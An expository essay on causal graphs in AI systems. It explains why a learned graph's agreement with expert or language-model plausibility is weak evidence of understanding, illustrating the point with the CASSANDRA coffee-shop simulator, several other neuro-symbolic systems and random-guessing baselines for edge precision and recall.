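# Whether a learned causal graph shows that a model understands its domain

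## What a causal graph states and what agreement with it can show

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. Each node stands for a variable, such as rainfall or the wetness of a road, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. Scientists have drawn diagrams like this by hand since the work of the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Computer programs now also infer them from data, which researchers call causal discovery or structure learning.

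In some AI systems, one component learns the arrows of a causal graph from data and another uses them to work out what an action would do. These systems are neuro-symbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as rules, programs or graphs. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) classes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as neuro-symbolic because a neural network proposes steps of a mathematical proof and a formal language, Lean, checks them.

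Learned causal graphs are appealing partly because people can read them, which they cannot do with a few million network weights. Researchers who build such systems therefore often support them by pointing out that the learned arrows look right. Sometimes they rely on their own sense of the domain (qualitative inspection), and sometimes they compare the learned graph with a reference graph drawn by experts or taken from the literature. How much this agreement proves depends on what a causal graph commits a researcher to, which is more than ordinary data can confirm.

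### Arrows as claims about interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains causal models with a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and where the knob is set. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. How well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put the meat on. A structural causal model has one equation for each of these dependences (flame = gas level × igniter, and so on), with a random noise term in each for whatever the model leaves out. The causal graph omits the form of the equations and shows only which variables appear in which. An arrow runs from gas level to flame because gas level appears in the flame's equation. Most methods require that the arrows never form a loop, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

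An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes, while every other equation stays the same. Suppose the knob is on high and someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(Flame = low). On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows that point into Flame. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob does not move, because the effects of an intervention follow only the direction of the arrows. The arrow gas level → flame means that, for some setting of the other variables, intervening to change the gas level would change the flame.

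Observational data, such as a log of a thousand ordinary barbecues, come from a system that nobody has deliberately altered for the test. Most available data are of this kind because experiments are often slow, impractical or unethical, as Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms*. But causal questions concern interventions, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) stress in *Causal Inference* that answering them takes assumptions beyond those that suffice for questions about association.

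### Two graphs, one set of data

Suppose A is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and B equals A 90% of the time, whichever value A has. Over many records, the proportions will be about 45% with both variables at 1, 45% with both at 0, and 5% for each of the two mismatches.

These records could come from a model with the graph A→B, in which A is a fair coin flip and B copies A with a 10% chance of error. A model with the graph B→A, in which B is the coin flip and A copies it with the same error rate, produces the same four frequencies. So could a model with a hidden common cause, in which A and B each independently copy an unrecorded coin flip correctly about 94.7% of the time.

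The models give different probabilities for A under an intervention. Setting B to 1, written do(B = 1), removes the only arrow in A→B. A is still a fair coin, so A = 1 has probability 0.5. In B→A, the intervention leaves the arrow intact and A still depends on B, so A = 1 has probability 0.9.

| | A→B | B→A | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal 1 in observational data | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
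| A = 1 under do(B = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B = 1 under do(A = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More records do not help, since every record is equally probable under all three models. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that the effect of do(x) depends on the causal model that generated the distribution, not on the distribution alone, and that two different models can generate the same distribution. Setting B would separate B→A from the other two models, but separating those two would also require an experiment on A.

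Observational data are somewhat more informative with three or more variables. The usual evidence is a pattern of conditional independences, which are cases where one variable carries no further information about another once a third is known. Graphs that imply the same pattern are Markov equivalent. Suppose X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known. The chain X→Y→Z, the reversed chain X←Y←Z and the fork X←Y→Z, in which Y drives both, all imply this, so independence tests can't distinguish them. In the collider X→Y←Z, X and Z start out independent and become dependent once Y is known. On the grill, for example, gas and igniter may be unrelated, but someone who sees no flame and knows the igniter was pressed can conclude that the gas is off. *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) gives the general rule that two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they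 join the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders between variables that are not themselves joined.

Even this much depends on assumptions. One is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the graph rather than coincidence. This fails if one variable raises another along one path and lowers it by the same amount along a second, because the two then look independent. Another assumption is that the data include every common cause. In an example from Squires and Uhler, a genetic modification makes both parents in a family of mice heavier. If the data omit the modification, the weights of these two unrelated mice are correlated even though neither affects the other.

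Stronger assumptions can pick out a single graph from observational data:

- The time order of the variables is known, so that only earlier ones can cause later ones. (This result also needs the absence of hidden common causes, and every combination of values has to be possible.)
- Effects are linear and the noise does not follow the Gaussian bell curve.
- Effects are nonlinear and the noise simply adds to them.
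- Effects are linear with Gaussian noise of equal variance for every variable.
- The variables are discrete and the noise has low entropy, which is to say little randomness.

Most of these work by finding an asymmetry between cause and effect. If B is a function of A plus independent noise, then fitting A as a function of B usually leaves an error that still depends on B, which shows that this direction is wrong. The A and B example has no such asymmetry. Swapping the names of the variables leaves all four frequencies unchanged, so a rule that uses only the frequencies and treats the two variables alike cannot favor either direction. Choosing between them requires an intervention or outside knowledge, such as which variable came first.

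It is often impossible to test from the available data whether such assumptions hold in a given domain. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that researchers choose among them largely by convention. Their main example is an alternative to faithfulness that concerns only correlations. Neither condition implies the other, both are equally untestable, and the standard argument for faithfulness supports both. Yet researchers have built much of the field on faithfulness and paid little attention to the alternative. The paper also notes that reliable real-world ground truth is scarce. This scarcity makes it tempting to judge the assumptions by how the finished graph looks.

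### Three claims in one sentence

An author who writes that a model "understands its domain", and offers a sensible-looking graph as the reason, may mean any of these:

- The graph matches the domain's causes.
- The system uses the graph to compute its predictions.
- The system predicts correctly under actions that were absent from its training data.

Matching the true graph and using a graph to make predictions are separate properties. Suppose the true graph is A→B. A system might display that graph to its users while an unrelated neural network produces all the predictions. Another system might compute everything from B→A, so it uses a graph that is wrong. A third might have no graph at all and just look up how often B is 1 when A is 1. Asked for the probability that B = 1 under do(A = 1), it will answer 0.9, which is correct even if nobody ever set A in its training data. The same kind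 of lookup gives 0.9 for the probability that A = 1 under do(B = 1), where the correct answer is 0.5.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation of a model's output plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached that output (a different sense of the word from the assumption about independences above). An explanation can have either property without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess whether someone will reoffend. A weaker form of this problem is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) cites earlier control experiments for the point that recovering information from a network's activations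 does not establish that the network uses it. To establish that, researchers have to alter the internal state and check that the output changes in the intended way and by more than it does after a random edit.

The term "world model" blurs the same distinctions. It usually means the part of a system that represents how its domain works and predicts what follows from actions, but usage varies. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes between a predictor, which specifies what is likely to come next; a representation, which compresses observations into usable variables; and a causal model, which specifies mechanisms and so can be used to analyse interventions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define the term by what a network represents internally and leave the effects of actions for later work.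 They deliberately do not infer a world model from accuracy. A lookup table from move sequences to boards would predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, but calling it a model of the game seems unhelpful.

Prediction under new actions seems the easiest of the three claims to check, since one can act and compare the result with the prediction, but someone must first specify which real action counts as which intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) works out this problem in detail. If the lever that sets B also disturbs A, then A may differ from 0.5 even though A→B is correct, and the failed prediction does not by itself show whether the model or the interpretation of the lever was wrong. A nearly correct graph can also give wrong predictions. In simulations where the truth was known, *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (2026)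 found that 51.1% of the runs whose graphs were close to the true one still got the effect of interest wrong by more than five percentage points.

People disagree about the word "understand", partly over which of these claims matters. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, sort the debate over language models into three camps: those who apply the word freely, those who insist on statistical descriptions, and those who think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Their own account emphasizes use, since it requires sound internal mechanisms that the right inputs reliably activate and that control the output. The causal accounts they survey emphasize prediction under actions, since they equate understanding with a grasp of what would happen if something changed. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*,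 proposes a deliberately minimal definition: an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects stably to its target and supports reliable prediction. By that standard, a system that had learned only the four frequencies for A and B would arguably understand something about them, though it could not determine which causes which. Freeborn accepts this kind of result and does not offer the definition as sufficient for causal or mechanistic understanding. Even without settling the meaning of the word, we can ask which of the three claims the evidence about a particular system supports.

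### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a learned graph agrees with what experts expect. Probability theory gives an exact rule for how far this should move anyone:

odds that the graph is right, after agreement = odds before × P(agreement if right) / P(agreement if wrong)

The fraction at the end is the evidence ratio. Suppose, as an invented example, that a graph has a 20% chance of being right before experts review it, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that experts would approve a right graph 90% of the time. If they would also approve a wrong graph 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and their approval raises the chance from 20% to about 27%. If they would approve a wrong graph only 5% of the time, the ratio is 18 and the chance rises to about 82%. The two cases differ only in how often experts would approve a wrong graph, and a paper that reports only their approval omits that rate.

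Agreement is therefore weak evidence whenever a wrong graph would probably have agreed too. If a wrong graph is as likely to agree as a right one, the ratio is 1 and agreement provides no evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it, and notes that some methods for explaining neural networks produce the same output after the network's weights have been randomised. Randomising the weights is a negative control, a comparison that contains no information about what is being tested. The equivalent for a causal graph is to give the judges a random graph with the same number of arrows and see how well it does.

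Observational data on A and B are exactly as probable under A→B as under B→A, however many records there are. Ten trials under do(B = 1) can distinguish the two graphs. If A = 1 in nine of the trials, the result is about 40 times as probable under B→A as under A→B. If A = 1 in only five, it is about 165 times as probable under A→B as under B→A.

P(agreement if wrong) is an average over the wrong graphs that the learning procedure might produce. An expert would reject most randomly drawn graphs, but if a procedure already fits the data, the wrong graphs it produces will mostly resemble the right one, with some arrows reversed or a hidden cause missing, and those are much harder to reject by eye. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the graph was selected for plausibility. One coffee-shop simulator uses a graph selected this way, and that graph could hardly fail to look plausible afterwards.

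The other complication is that the starting odds are probably not high for real data. According to *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025), Nastl and Hardt ran three discovery methods on 16 real data sets and found that using the causes the methods picked out gave no better predictions outside the original domain than using every available variable. This evidence is indirect, since even the true causes might not help under every kind of shift, but it gives little reason to assume high starting odds.

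The rule applies separately to each of the three claims. For the claim of use, inspecting the graph gives a ratio close to 1 even when the judges are excellent, because a displayed graph looks just as sensible whether or not the system uses it to make predictions.

### What inspection is good for

Inspecting the graph is still useful, though it is often better for rejecting a graph than for proving one right. In the example with the 60% approval rate, approval multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but rejection divides them by four, lowering the chance of being right from 20% to about 6%. An arrow from the cooked meat back to the gas knob, or from a patient's recovery to an earlier prescription, reveals a mislabelled column or a broken assumption in seconds, without an experiment.

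A knowledgeable reader may also add information that the data lack. The clearest example is time order, which can reduce a class of equivalent graphs to a single one. A reader who knows that A always happens before B can rule out B→A, though a hidden common cause remains possible. A definite fact like this about the domain is much more useful than a general impression that the arrows seem reasonable, because the reader can state it and others can check it.

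Inspecting the graph also suggests what to test. Every arrow implies a result for some intervention, so a judge who doubts an arrow can test it by running that intervention. Chiatti and colleagues point out that causal models are modular, which makes it natural to revise one part and keep the rest. But a judge who marks down every unexpected arrow will also mark down a correct graph wherever accepted opinion is wrong, and that lowers P(agreement if right). In gene regulation, where Squires and Uhler note that nobody knows the graph in advance, an arrow that no biologist expected could be an error or the most useful part of the graph. Biologists can find out by altering the first gene and measuring the second.

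## A coffee-shop simulator: a graph chosen for plausibility and then judged plausible

A coffee-shop manager who raises the price of a cup knows the new price but can't be sure how many people will come in tomorrow. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, January 2026) describes a neuro-symbolic world model for such businesses. A language model writes ordinary code for the certain effects, and a causal graph with neural networks covers the uncertain ones. The paper tests the system in two simulated businesses, a coffee shop and a theme park, where an agent uses the model to decide what to do each day. It also shows the graph the system learned for the coffee shop and discusses which of its arrows make sense.

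### How the system builds its model

The system starts from a manual for the game and a set of recorded games. For the coffee shop, a simple rule-following agent played 100 games, and the researchers used 90 of them for training.

The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the manual and writes Python functions that specify what each action changes, what changes every day regardless of the action (such as paying salaries), and when an action is allowed. The system then runs this code on recorded days. Where a prediction is wrong, the language model proposes corrections, and the system keeps the best one only if it also improves predictions on a separate sample of recorded days. In the coffee-shop planning tests, the researchers replaced this component with the true simulator, so any difference between agents comes from the uncertain part.

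The coffee shop has eight variables, six of which are uncertain: money, coffee stock, milk stock, customers, satisfaction and cleanliness. Each of the six has its own neural network, which predicts a distribution of possible values so that a planner can sample many possible outcomes for the next day. The causal graph determines which other variables' values for that same day each network receives as input. If an arrow runs from satisfaction to customers, the program samples a value for satisfaction first and passes it to the network for customers.

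To find a graph, the language model first puts the variables in an order in which one could compute them. It then picks the direct causes of each variable from those before it. Repeating this gives five starting graphs. The system then runs simulated annealing from each one, a search that makes small random changes and keeps most of those that raise a score. Here each change adds, removes or flips one arrow, and the search discards any graph with a loop. At first it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck, but it gradually stops doing so.

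The search covers at most about 500 graphs, starting in a region that the language model chose, while six variables alone allow about 3.8 million loop-free graphs. This limit is based on 100 steps from each start, but the appendix gives the number as 100 in one place and 50 in another.

### The weight on plausibility

The search maximizes this score:

J(E; D) = (1/|D|) log p(D | E) − λ₁ |E| / |V|² + λ₂ log p(E | V, L)

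E is the set of arrows, V the set of variables, D the recorded transitions from one day to the next, and L the manual. The first term rewards a graph whose networks fit the data. The middle term penalizes arrows, so a simpler graph scores higher if it fits equally well. For the last term, the system describes the proposed dependencies to the language model, asks whether they are plausible, and takes the probability that the model gives to "yes". The prompt has the language model answer False if any dependency is implausible, but it allows sensible dependencies that the manual doesn't mention.

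The researchers set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 100. The plausibility term then contributes the following:

| Probability of "yes" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | −1.0 |
| 0.90 | −10.5 |
| 0.50 | −69.3 |
| 0.01 | −460.5 |

By comparison, removing one arrow from an eight-variable graph raises the score by 10/64, or about 0.16. Removing every arrow from the densest possible graph would raise it by only about 4. Lymperopoulos and colleagues chose λ₁ to put this penalty on roughly the same scale as the fit to the data. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 in the language model's confidence therefore lowers the score by more than twice the largest possible penalty on arrows. In practice the model's answers tend to be near-certain either way, and they write in the appendix that the language model provides a "nearly hard constraint" on the search.

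This weight is far higher than probability theory would give it. The paper introduces the search as finding the most probable graph, the one that maximizes p(D | E) × p(E | V, L). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of transitions, as the score does, would leave the plausibility term with a weight of 1/|D|. Ninety games of at most 50 days give at most 4,500 transitions, so that weight would be about 1/4,500. A weight of 100 is up to 450,000 times larger. (The comparison is rough, because the system trains its networks with a different measure of fit from the log-probability in the formula.)

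The balance also stays the same however much data the system has. Under Bayes' rule, enough data will outweigh any prior that does not exclude a graph. Here the first term is an average over transitions, so recording ten times as many games would leave the plausibility term just as dominant. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, had already warned about scores that simply add a language model's judgement to a measure of fit, because the two numbers are on different scales and either can outweigh the other.

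If the search keeps a graph, right or wrong, only when the language model finds it plausible given the manual, a reader who checks the finished graph against the same manual will probably approve it either way. The evidence ratio is then close to 1, so the reader's approval is little evidence that the graph is right.

The language model's approval may still be good evidence, but it counts only once. In the earlier example, a lenient judge's approval raised the chance that a graph is right from 20% to about 27%. If the language model is that judge and a person then approves the graph by the same standard, the chance stays at about 27%. To raise it further, the person must know something that the language model did not use.

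### Reading the finished graph

The starting graph shown in the paper captures the broad relations but leaves some variables out. Milk stock, for example, is connected to nothing. After the search, the graph includes an arrow from satisfaction to customers. Lymperopoulos and colleagues present this as a discovery that higher satisfaction brings in more customers on the same day, a relation "not explicitly stated in the description".

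The manual in their appendix nearly states this arrow, describing the number of customers as "a direct result of their happiness". It leaves the timing open. One passage has yesterday's mood influencing today's crowd, and another has word of mouth bringing in future customers. Only the same-day effect is missing, and the prompt allowed the language model to accept sensible arrows that the manual omits. So this arrow is a weak example of learning something from the data that the text had not already suggested.

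The final graph also has an arrow between coffee stock and milk stock, which the researchers call spurious. This supports their reading, because the arrow had passed the plausibility check and rejecting it shows that they did not simply copy the language model's judgement. They still conclude that the graph as a whole fits the data well and remains consistent with the manual. The search had a nearly hard constraint of consistency with the manual, so that conclusion was close to guaranteed.

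The data would favor the coffee–milk arrow because every cup sold uses both ingredients, so their stocks fall together. A graph in which sales affect each stock separately would explain this without an arrow between them. But according to the manual, a shop can serve only as many people as it has beans and milk for. If the beans run out at noon, the remaining milk goes unused. Coffee stock can therefore affect milk stock by limiting the number of cups sold. The arrow could be an error or shorthand for this indirect effect, depending on exactly what one would change and when.

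The graph's arrows also show only some of the model's dependencies. According to the paper's equation, each network receives its parents in the graph plus all of the previous day's values, the chosen action, and the deterministic values for both days. The six networks therefore have 36 inputs from the previous day's six uncertain variables alone, while a loop-free graph can have at most 15 same-day arrows among those variables. A missing arrow from cleanliness to customers doesn't mean that cleanliness has no influence, because the model may still use yesterday's cleanliness to predict today's customers.

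This also makes the same-day arrow from satisfaction to customers harder to interpret. The network for customers already has yesterday's satisfaction, so the arrow can help only if today's satisfaction adds information. That information could reflect a real same-day effect of satisfaction on customers, or an effect in the other direction, such as a crowded shop annoying the people in it, since both would produce the same association.

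### Nearly equal errors, very unequal budgets

The stronger evidence for the system is how much agents earned when they used it. The researchers compared the full system with three reduced versions. The first has no same-day arrows and predicts each variable independently. The second starts the search from a random graph and drops the language-model term. The third replaces the learned graph with a linear one in random order. Each agent played 36 games of 50 days.

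| Version | Error, money | Error, customers | Error, satisfaction | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 128.8 | 32.6 | 3.1 | 9,951 ± 820 |
| Independent variables | 126.1 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 4,853 ± 3,689 |
| Random start, no language-model term | 127.3 | 31.3 | 2.9 | 1,670 ± 1,475 |
| Random linear graph | 133.2 | 30.3 | 3.0 | 988 ± 698 |

The errors are root-mean-square, a measure of the typical size of a miss that gives large misses extra weight. For the three variables not shown, the versions differ by at most 12%. The paper doesn't define the ± figures for the budgets.

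Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe prediction accuracy as statistically the same across the versions. This is right except for the independent version, which is about 13% worse than the full system at predicting customers, a gap well outside the margins they give. More strikingly, the random linear graph predicts customers better than any other version but earns the least money. The version without the language-model term has lower errors than the full system on all three measures in the table but earns about a sixth as much.

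In the theme park, the agent builds rides, runs shops and hires staff, and the main measure is whether it avoids bankruptcy. The test used three park layouts that were not in the training data.

| Version | Surviving at 10 days | At 30 days | At 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95% ± 5% | 95% ± 5% | 95% ± 5% |
| Random linear graph | 54% ± 15% | 47% ± 16% | 47% ± 16% |
| Independent variables | 90% ± 9% | 29% ± 14% | 29% ± 14% |
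| WALL-E with tree search | 66% ± 5% | 40% ± 15% | 27% ± 14% |

WALL-E is an earlier system in which a language model predicts the next state itself, with the help of learned rules. It was so slow that the researchers cut its planning to 2 rounds of search, against 90 for the others, which makes the comparison with it uneven. The comparison among the versions of CASSANDRA is fairer, and the errors on the uncertain variables are again almost identical (0.248 for the full system, 0.249 for the linear graph and 0.254 for independent variables, after rescaling).

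The reduced versions rank in a different order in the two businesses. In the coffee shop, independent prediction earned about five times as much as the random linear graph, and the researchers suggest that wrong arrows make a model rely on brittle correlations. In the theme park, the linear graph had the higher survival rate at the end, which they attribute to its capturing at least some dependencies. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they could account for either ranking. The theme-park results also omit the version without the language-model term, so they do not show how much of the success there came from the language model.

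### What a high budget is evidence of

Planning tests whether the agent can predict the effects of its own choices, which prediction on recorded games does not test. To choose a price, the agent predicts what would happen at several prices and picks the best, and its budget then depends on what actually happens. Its choices differ from those of the simple agent that produced the training data, so it regularly needs predictions for situations that were rare or absent in that data. If it wrongly predicts that a very high price will earn the most, it will choose that price. The final budget therefore partly tests predictions under intervention, and the full system passed this test by a wide margin.

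But it tests the model's prediction of what follows an action, which may not depend on the direction of a same-day arrow. Suppose satisfaction and customers both depend on yesterday's state and today's price, and one arrow joins them. As with A and B earlier, a model that fits well produces each combination of the two with the same frequency whichever way the arrow points, and here that holds at every price. The agent sets the price and never sets satisfaction directly, so it would make the same choices and end with the same budget. The same is true for any reversal that leaves the graph Markov equivalent to the original.

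So the low budgets of the random graphs are poor evidence that their arrows pointed the wrong way. They more likely reflect missing connections, extra connections that made the networks fit noise, or an unfinished search. An unfinished search is especially likely in the version without the language-model term, since 50 or 100 steps from a random start may not be enough. That version also changes both the starting graph and the score. The paper has no version with the language model's starting graphs and λ₂ set to zero, which would show whether the plausibility term helps when the search starts from a good graph.

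The gap between prediction error and budget does not by itself show that the full system had captured the causes, because similar gaps appear in world models that have no causal graph. Lymperopoulos and colleagues suggest something like this inference when they write that a model can be accurate on average without capturing causal relations. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) traces the finding to 2020 work by Lambert and colleagues, who showed that accuracy and control performance are only loosely connected in agents that plan with a learned model. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), three versions of one model had prediction errors of 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, relative to assuming that nothing moves. With nearby goals, their success rates rose as error fell, from 78% to 84% to 94%, but with distant goals, the two most accurate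 versions did worse than choosing actions at random.

One reason is that an average error counts all mistakes equally. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to a model's belief about a single variable, the one indicating which of the agent's two goals was active. Of 240 attempts, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time, and the total prediction error did not indicate which attempts would fail. In the coffee shop, an error of 30 customers probably does little harm on a quiet day with full shelves, but it could ruin the shop when it is spending the last of its money on milk. A model can avoid the harmful mistakes because it has the right causal structure, or because its errors happen to fall elsewhere.

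The results support a more modest claim, that the language model supplied useful information about these simulators. This is unsurprising, because it had been given their manuals. A real coffee shop has no manual written by the people who made its rules. One way to measure how much such a text contributes is to vary it. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) did this for a related system called Pinductor, with prompts that ranged from no task description to a full one, and concluded that the system relies on both the language model's prior knowledge and feedback from the data. A stronger test for CASSANDRA would give the language model a false manual, in which crowds form when customers are unhappy, and leave the simulator unchanged. If the final graph and its networks matched the false manual, that would show that the arrows came from the text.

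### Two experiments on the disputed arrows

In a simulator, one can also test the arrows directly. To test satisfaction → customers, one would fix yesterday's state, today's price and the stock, then overwrite today's satisfaction with a high value in half of the runs, do(satisfaction = high), and a low value in the other half, do(satisfaction = low). A second set of runs would overwrite the number of customers instead.

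| How the shop really works | Today's customers when one sets satisfaction | Today's satisfaction when one sets customers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction affects customers the same day | Change | No change |
| Customers affect satisfaction the same day | No change | Change |
| Only yesterday's satisfaction affects customers | No change | No change |
| An unrecorded factor moves both | No change | No change |

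Setting yesterday's satisfaction would separate the last two rows, because only in the third would today's customers respond.

Detecting an average difference of ten customers takes only about 170 simulated days in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. This assumes that the number of customers varies between identical runs by about as much as the model's prediction error (33).

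The coffee–milk arrow needs more care because running out of beans can leave milk unused. One would change the coffee stock before opening, first letting sales respond and then holding the number of cups sold fixed.

| How the shop really works | Milk left, sales free | Milk left, sales fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee stock affects milk stock directly | Changes | Changes |
| Coffee stock limits sales, and sales use up milk | Changes | No change |
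| Sales use up both, and coffee never runs short | No change | No change |

Only the first row would justify a direct arrow from coffee to milk in a graph that also contains sales. The paper's text doesn't give the direction of the arrow, so a full test would repeat the runs with the two ingredients swapped. Running the same interventions in the learned model would show whether it predicts the size of each effect as well as its existence.

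An even simpler check for the coffee shop is to read the simulator's source code, which shows exactly which variables enter each calculation. Those dependencies form a reference graph in the strict sense, but Lymperopoulos and colleagues report no comparison with it. They promise to release the code on publication. The theme park simulator is already public and well suited to experiments. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave it a sandbox mode in which a player can undo actions and grant the park extra money. They also replayed identical action sequences ten times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

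### Priors in other systems

Three systems are too few to show how common this pattern is, but there are signs that it is widespread. Wu and colleagues say the mainstream way to combine language models with causal discovery is to use the model's causal judgements as prior knowledge, and they cite four studies that add those judgements to the score, as CASSANDRA does. They object to the practice altogether, arguing that a language model may be used to guide the search but that only the data should determine which arrows stay. A graph found that way would be somewhat more informative to inspect, though a short search that starts from plausible graphs will still tend to end at a plausible one.

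*NeSy-Edge* (Ye, Lapkovskis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in networked computers that takes its priors from historical records. The system converts log messages into types of event, counts each type in one-minute windows and infers which events cause which. It looks for arrow weights that fit these counts, while penalizing each arrow in proportion to the size of its weight. The penalty is small if the historical records support the arrow, moderate if they contain nothing about it, and largest if they support the reverse. When the data fit both directions equally well, the system chooses the historical direction, however many logs there are. If two directions remain similarly plausible at the end, it again keeps the one with more historical support.

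The researchers judged the graphs mainly by where the known root cause of a fault appeared in the ranked list of arrows. Its average position was 1.00, 1.74 and 1.28 on three sets of logs, against 5.78, 20.92 and 33.71 for DYNOTEARS, the same method without priors. This is a large practical gain for an engineer who wants to find the fault quickly. But the historical pairs may overlap with the answers to the 190 test cases, and the more they do, the less the result shows that the system learned the causes. If the pairs already include "disk failure causes write error", a graph built to favor that arrow will naturally rank it first. Ye and colleagues describe a separate reference set for parsing the logs, but they don't describe keeping the causal priors separate from the test cases. They also didn't test the arrows experimentally, for example by causing a fault deliberately and recording which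 events followed.

*PRCD-MAP* (Shan and Zhou, 2026) learns from the data how far to trust each suggested arrow, rather than giving the prior a fixed weight. Each suggestion is a probability, and a trust setting either pulls it towards 0.5, where it has no effect, or leaves it near its original value. Shan and Zhou prove that if the suggestions are no better than coin flips, the learned trust falls to its minimum and the method behaves as if it had no prior. Agreement between the learned graph and the prior means more than it does for CASSANDRA, because bad suggestions would have lost their influence. However, the method sets its initial trust by comparing the suggestions with the strength of the correlations. A correlation is the same in both directions, so this comparison can't check which way an arrow should point.

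*Speech World Model* (Zhou, Lian and colleagues, 2025) fixes its entire graph in advance, based on theories of communication. It divides the understanding of an utterance into four parts: the context, the speaker's emotion, the type of speech act (such as a question or an apology) and the underlying intent. Context and emotion affect the speech act, and all three affect the intent. The graph agrees with theory by construction, so the question is whether it does better than a graph without the theory.

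For comparison, they used a fully connected graph, in which every part can influence every other, although they call it random.

| Accuracy | Context | Emotion | Speech act | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined causal graph | 69.4% | 73.5% | 65.3% | 81.4% |
| Fully connected graph | 69.7% | 74.0% | 67.5% | 83.6% |

The fully connected graph is slightly more accurate on all four parts, but the causal graph trains much faster, in 2.07 hours rather than 10.39. Zhou and colleagues also found that the strongest connection in the fully connected graph changes with the training settings, which they take as a sign of spurious correlations. They may be right, but the connection could also change because several routes carry the same information, so that the network can use any of them and be equally accurate. The arrows in the predefined causal graph could not have changed, because the researchers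 fixed them.

The researchers set one part of the trained model to each of its possible values, such as anger or joy for the emotion, and measured how much the predictions of another part changed. On average, these interventions moved the downstream probabilities by about 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that the system uses its graph. It is not evidence about whether anger changes how people speak, because the researchers changed the network's emotion value and not anyone's emotion. Removing the arrow from emotion to speech act lowered accuracy on speech acts from 65.3% to 61.9%, but removing the arrow from context to speech act left it at 65.3%.

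Even the useful arrow may reflect how the researchers made the training labels. Their four collections of recordings had no speech-act labels, so they used a language model, Vicuna, to add them. For each utterance, they gave Vicuna the transcript and any existing labels, including the speaker's emotion where known, and told it to base its choice on both. Some of the dependence of speech act on emotion may therefore come from the labelling procedure. To test this, the researchers could have people label the speech acts without seeing the emotion labels, and then remove the arrow again.

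## A Danish health cohort: how much agreement chance produces

When a reference graph exists, researchers can count how many of its connections a learned graph gets right, which is more exact than judging whether the learned graph looks plausible. But the count also needs a baseline, because a random graph will get some connections right by chance. The biostatistician Petersen (2025) calculates how many in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* and finds that in some settings chance alone produces very good scores.

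Her first example has five variables. The true graph has eight edges and the estimated graph has seven, six of which are correct. (An edge here is a connection between two variables, whatever its direction.) Researchers usually summarize such a result with two measures:

- precision = correct edges / edges in the estimated graph = 6/7 ≈ 0.86
- recall = correct edges / edges in the true graph = 6/8 = 0.75

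No algorithm produced this graph, and its scores are typical of chance. Petersen drew 1,000 random graphs with seven edges each, and their median precision and recall were 0.86 and 0.75. Established algorithms do not score much better than this on simulated data, and they typically do much worse on real data.

### Why guessing scores so well

Five variables form ten pairs, and the true graph connects eight of them. Only two pairs are wrong, so a graph with seven edges must get at least five right. This is like drawing seven balls from an urn that holds eight white balls and two black ones. The number of correct edges follows the hypergeometric distribution:

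P(k correct) = C(T, k) × C(M − T, E − k) / C(M, E)

M is the number of pairs, T the number of edges in the true graph and E the number in the estimated graph. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With M = 10, T = 8 and E = 7, there are only three possible results:

| Correct edges | Probability | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.7% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 46.7% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
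| 7 | 6.7% | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The average number of correct edges from guessing is E × T / M, or 5.6. Dividing by E gives an expected precision of T / M, the density of the true graph (the share of pairs that it connects). Dividing by T gives an expected recall of E / M, the density of the estimated graph, so guessing more edges raises recall. Connecting all ten pairs gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8 without any knowledge of the domain.

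A random graph with seven edges gets six or more of them right 53% of the time. It gets all seven right 6.7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so no seven-edge graph in this example could have shown that an algorithm was doing better than chance.

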